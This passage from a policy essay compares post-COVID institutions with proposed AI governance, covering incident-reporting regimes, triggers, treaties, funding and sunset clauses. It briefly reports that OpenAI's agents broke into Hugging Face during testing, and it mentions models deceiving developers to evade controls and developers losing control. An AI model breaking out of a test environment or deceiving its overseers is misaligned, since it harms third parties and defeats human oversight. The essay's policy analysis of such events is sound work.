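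By early December, according to AP, legislators had not agreed on which proposals to put into a final law or whether it should override stricter state rules. For example, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican partner had not accepted the changes, Lau and colleagues report. Trump remained opposed to anything that might slow the industry.

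### Which COVID-19 lessons apply

The clearest lesson for AI is that bodies created at a president's discretion are easy to lose. The Super Intelligence Force brings together senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and must report to Trump within 120 days. Trahan complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The White House biosecurity unit had the same weakness before 2018. A law would help, but the pandemic office had one and still lost its staff, so Congress would also need to provide money and give someone outside the White House a reason to complain.

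Having proposals ready also matters for AI. Legislators could turn to audits, incident reports and shutdown powers within weeks because people had been drafting such rules for years. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat in Congress in November, and a new caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess future incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. But biosecurity specialists had similar plans before 2020, and Congress still left out the long-term money.

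Blame may be easier to assign for the July break-in than for COVID-19. Governments still argue about where COVID-19 came from, but OpenAI itself investigated the break-in and published a report on it. The AI incident therefore has a clearer cause, which is one of the conditions associated with lasting reform. It is less clear why the agents behaved as they did. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that such behavior was getting harder to understand as models became more powerful.

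OpenAI's pauses are modest evidence against Tan's model, in which a player who stops while its rival continues gains nothing. OpenAI stopped anyway, perhaps because the break-in threatened its reputation and legal position more than its competitors'. Tan agrees that this kind of harm to the player itself can slow a race. But a company gives up little by pausing for two weeks. OpenAI's request for mandatory rules fits his model better, since a company that fears being overtaken has good reason to want its rivals bound as well. It may also prefer one national law to a different one in each state.

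COVID-19 is a poor guide to the size of the reaction to an AI warning shot. The 2026 incidents injured nobody and most people only read about them, so the alarm may fade sooner. But AI companies will keep releasing new models, so AI is unlikely to disappear from the news the way pandemics do between outbreaks.

### Why it is too early to judge

Early December 2026 is less than five months after the July break-in. The equivalent point after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency was June 2020. By then, Congress had approved trillions of dollars in emergency spending, and trust in doctors was near its peak. No state had yet passed the laws that would limit health officials' powers, and the pandemic office was still two and a half years away. Anyone judging the response at that point would have missed most of what lasted and most of what failed.

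The early signs can at least show whether the companies and the government keep their first promises. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The task force's report is due around then, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

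## Designing crisis-made rules and institutions to last

The people drafting AI rules in December 2026 could still choose who would enforce them, who would pay and when they would expire. These choices matter more for rare disasters than for common ones because a government can close a pandemic office and see no harm for decades, while a town that closes its fire station will regret it within weeks.

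### The odds of lasting until the next pandemic

Suppose a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has a chance p of starting in any given year, and a government has a chance h of closing its pandemic office. Assume that both chances stay the same every year, that neither affects the other, and that a closed office never reopens. If both events fall in the same year, count the pandemic as coming first. The chance that a year passes with neither event is (1 − p) × (1 − h). Adding up the chances that the pandemic finds the office open in the first year, the second, the third and so on gives:

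chance that the office still exists = p ÷ [1 − (1 − p) × (1 − h)] = p ÷ (p + h − ph)

| Chance of a pandemic each year | Office closes with a 10% chance each year | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 2% | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| 3% | 24% | 38% | 76% |

If the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent each year, cutting a pandemic-preparedness office's annual risk of closure from 10 to 1 per cent raises from 17 to 67 per cent the chance that it will still exist when the next pandemic begins. This does as much good as making the office four times as effective.

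The 2 per cent figure is plausible but uncertain. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year relative to world population, and combined the historical spread of intensities with the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once every 59 years, which is a 1.7 per cent chance each year. Their summary also gives a 38 per cent chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, but that figure is for an event eight times as intense, over a 100-year lifetime.

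The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). According to Likelier, a website that compiles odds, the correction fixed a coding error and roughly halved the probabilities, to between 0.75 and 1 per cent for a pandemic like COVID-19. Likelier's account calls for some caution because it wrongly applies the 38 per cent figure to a period of 20 years. Simulations in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) provide better support for the 2 per cent figure, putting the annual chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent.

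Closed offices can reopen, so assuming they never do is too pessimistic. The White House biosecurity unit closed in 2018 and reopened in 2021. If an open office has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year and a closed one has a 20 per cent chance of reopening, the office will be open two-thirds of the time in the long run. But it will be able to do its job less often than that, because a reopened office needs months to hire people.

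### Laws that someone can enforce

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress, while a president can undo an order by signing another. But a statute that protects an institution's legal existence may not keep it staffed. The White House pandemic office still existed in law when its last employee left. A stronger statute would set deadlines for officials' duties and let people sue when officials miss them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to carry out a mandatory duty, and environmental groups have used such suits to make the agency issue rules it had delayed.

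Congress could give states a similar right to sue over late pandemic reviews, if the courts accepted that a late review harmed the states. But whoever sues can end up setting the agency's priorities, and an error in the statute stays until Congress finds time to fix it.

### Money outside the yearly budget

A levy makes an industry pay for protection, so legislators do not have to fund it every year. Under WHO's 2011 framework for pandemic influenza, companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests using WHO's laboratory network together contribute $28 million a year. WHO's members set the sum at half the network's running costs. The companies have a reason to pay because they need the viruses that the network collects. The drawback is that WHO depends on companies whose products it also evaluates.

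Oil companies pay for spills in a similar way. In countries that belong to the international compensation funds, a company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea contributes in proportion to the amount it receives. The American fund has been less reliable. Congress created it in 1986 but did not start the oil tax that funds it until after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The tax expired at the end of 1994, and companies did not pay it again until 2006.

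An endowment, such as the $250 billion pandemic trust fund that Tabarrok proposed, replaces yearly funding requests with a single very large one, but legislators can still take the money back. The 2010 health reform law set up a permanent fund for prevention and public health, and two years later Congress cut it by $6.25 billion to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients.

An unwilling administration can also decline to spend, so independent funding protects an agency better from neglect than from people who want to close it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its budget from the central bank. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the central bank that he needed no money for the next quarter, and the administration tried to dismiss most of the staff. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could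 draw by almost half.

### Users and defenders

Regular use protects older institutions as well as those built after COVID-19. CDC founded its Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, partly out of fear of biological attack. No such attack came, but the trainees investigated polio, food poisoning and other ordinary outbreaks, and CDC was still recruiting new classes in the 2020s. However, routine work could take up all the time meant for emergencies.

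In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms after they become law. Most of his cases were American laws that served a broad public at the expense of organised interests. He found that such a law is more likely to last if it breaks up the coalition that supported the old arrangement, and if companies and other groups make investments that pay off only while the law remains in place. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a reform creates beneficiaries, investments and routines that later strengthen or undermine it.

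Airline deregulation had both advantages. After the 1978 law, Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, which left no agency to run the old system and little demand for it from the industry. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but its benefits were spread over millions of taxpayers who never organised to defend it, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks. Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, another of Patashnik's cases, after little more than a year because many older people objected to paying for it.

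Patashnik's cases are few and mostly economic, and none involves an emergency office, but his account helps explain why the 1962 drug law lasted and the White House pandemic office lost its staff. It also suggests that rules and institutions are most at risk in their first years, before those investments exist. If so, h is not constant, and a new office needs the most protection when it opens.

AI companies agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors, who could become defenders of this kind. Financial auditing offers a precedent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors, funded by fees from listed companies. House Republicans tried to abolish the board through a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong there. AI auditors would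 have a similar interest in keeping audits compulsory, and in making them longer and more expensive than necessary. American farm subsidies began as an emergency measure in 1933, and their beneficiaries have successfully defended them long after the emergency ended.

### Treaties that tighten by schedule

The Montreal Protocol required relatively little at first. In 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the 1990s, with ten extra years for developing countries. They also agreed to have experts review the science at least every four years. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, they decided in 1990 to phase the gases out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

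They could do this quickly because the treaty distinguishes between adjustments and amendments. An adjustment speeds up cuts in a substance the treaty already covers. If governments cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment then binds every party without further ratification. An amendment, which is needed to add new substances, binds only the countries that ratify it.

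Governments give up some control by joining such a treaty, since a majority could later bind them to cuts they opposed. Scheduled cuts also need a measure that stays tied to the harm. A tonne of a refrigerant gas does the same damage every year, but the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop covering dangerous models. An AI treaty could instead add duties on a schedule, for example by requiring incident reports at first and outside tests from a set date. The dispute over vaccine sharing might also be easier to settle with a gradual schedule, in which a small reserved share of vaccines grew as manufacturers opened factories in more countries.

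### Triggers and drills

With an automatic trigger, no frightened or reluctant official has to decide that an emergency has begun. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of a single case of smallpox or SARS, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Chatham House recommends similar triggers for AI. Once an incident met a predefined condition, a government could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and contact other governments through agreed channels. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would apply.

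A trigger's usefulness depends on how it is defined. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had precise triggers, and a deadly Ebola epidemic did not meet them. But if a trigger is too sensitive, officials learn to ignore it.

Drills can reveal a badly chosen trigger before a real emergency. Since Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants and nearby authorities have had to hold a full emergency exercise every two years, with federal evaluators watching. The exercises take a good deal of staff time, which is wasted if nobody acts on the results. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but had not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

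### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House argues that governments should draft AI agreements now and keep them ready, because crises more often set existing plans in motion than produce new ones. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. American officials had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to adopt one, and informal talks let countries explore positions without committing to them.

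An off-the-shelf agreement of this kind would need a settled core, including its scope, main duties and general approach to compliance. It would also need separate parts that governments could adapt to the crisis they faced, and existing bodies ready to enforce it. According to Chatham House, drafting is easier in calm conditions because governments can leave hard questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who pays until they approve the text.

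This last piece of advice is risky. WHO's members also left the hard terms of vaccine sharing for later, and the Pandemic Agreement still lacks the annex meant to settle them. A draft that leaves out who pays may spare governments only the easy part of the negotiation. Settling at least one version of the hard terms would be more useful, even if governments later changed it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build a more drastic measure, an "Off Switch", before they have the will to use it. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that current AI development will probably end in human extinction, but they argue that people who doubt the danger should still want the ability to stop.

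The argument is sound, but an off switch would be unusually hard to maintain. Governments might need it once or never, and the companies it could shut down would have strong reasons to lobby against it. It would be most likely to last if it shared equipment and staff with a system in regular use, such as one that monitors advanced chips for export control.

### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

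*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a design that involves more day-to-day work. Before releasing a frontier AI system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system is not unacceptably dangerous. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a company has claimed that its system cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using it to plan an attack on an electrical substation. The company would have to report this even if the attack failed.

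The company would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate the response to any immediate danger. The agency could then examine the system and the company's records, work out the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega modelled these rules on those for nuclear power, aviation and laboratory safety. In 2024, an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the nuclear regulator began research that led to new fire rules for plants in 1980.

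Near misses are common enough to keep such an agency busy between disasters, which should help it survive. Ortega acknowledges that a company can reduce its reporting by making fewer claims, and he suggests letting the agency review each document before release. A larger gap is that the proposal covers only publicly released systems. As written, it might not have covered the most alarming AI incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

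Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and in 2025 the government added AI security to the dangers that its national emergency plan covers. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) want regulators to fill in the first two phases by requiring frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance how it will test for dangerous abilities, what result would cross a threshold, and what safeguards it would then add. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

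Using an existing law avoids the long wait for a new institution, and a legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a voluntary promise. But a developer that sets its own thresholds can still raise them as its models improve, so regulators would need power over the thresholds as well as the paperwork.

Ortega gives the deadlines below for nuclear plants and laboratories, and Zhang and colleagues those in existing AI rules.

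| Rule or proposal | Event | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulation | Safety events at a plant | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| US rules on genetic engineering research | An organism escapes containment | 24 hours |
| California's frontier AI law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's frontier AI law | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
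| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a safety claim | 24 hours |

### A stress test of the triggers

Short deadlines achieve little if the law does not count an event as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* by designing criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the event, whether the event belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. A few events trigger escalation even before anyone is hurt, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), help with making a weapon of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control.

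The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, much as officials do in a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two met those for a lower-level alert, and three required no international response.

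The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for harm that builds up. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. No single image would have triggered escalation, so the criteria identified the problem only when applied to the images as a group.

Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness, and others, in existing law. California's law doesn't provide for adding up related incidents, and its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most reporting duties in California and the EU begin only after someone is harmed. California's exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. On that reading, California's law might not have required a report of the break-in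 at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI.

For continuing harms, such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health, the researchers suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Companies would all have to measure the harm continuously and in the same way. Disease surveillance already works like this, so ordinary winter flu does not trigger an emergency declaration.

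The test is limited because the researchers both wrote the criteria and judged how well they worked, and because it covered only ten incidents. Neither the deepfakes nor the mental health cases reached the "severe" level in any one category of harm, so escalating them required judgement that another assessor might not share. But the test needed few resources, and legislators could run the same exercise on a bill before passing it.

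### When rules should expire

Making a rule permanent helps only if the rule is good, and legislators who act in fear make mistakes. The lifeboat law that followed the *Titanic* helped make the *Eastland* top-heavy. Rules for AI are likely to become outdated faster than rules for ships because the technology changes quickly.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In principle, this forces them to re-examine the evidence once the fear has passed. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, with a House of Commons vote every six months, and most of those powers had ended by the spring of 2022. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, is a less encouraging example. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress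 made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the others until they lapsed in 2020, during a dispute over surveillance.

Sunset clauses are dangerous for institutions that must be kept ready between crises. Suppose legislators must renew a pandemic office every five years, do so 80 per cent of the time, and never close it otherwise. If the annual chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, the office has only a 35 per cent chance of existing when the next one arrives. A 95 per cent renewal rate would raise that chance to 68 per cent. Renewal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the office, as when party leaders dropped the renewal of the American preparedness act from a spending package in December 2024.

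Scheduled review reverses the default, so the rule continues if legislators do nothing. The Montreal Protocol works this way, with assessments every four years that led governments to strengthen the treaty. But legislators can ignore a review. Canada's Emergencies Act goes further by requiring a public inquiry whenever a government uses it. After the government invoked the act against protesters in 2022, the judge leading the inquiry took evidence from ministers and concluded they had met the legal standard, though a federal court later disagreed.

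Whether a crisis measure expires by default should depend on who suffers if legislators forget to act. Coercive powers should expire quickly, because an unneeded curfew confines everyone. Monitoring, research and reporting should continue until someone makes a case for ending them, since an unneeded wastewater laboratory wastes only a little money. For AI, this would mean a permanent duty to report incidents and a permanent agency to investigate them, with regular review of the technical thresholds. An emergency order to shut down a model could lapse after 30 days unless a court or the legislature extended it.
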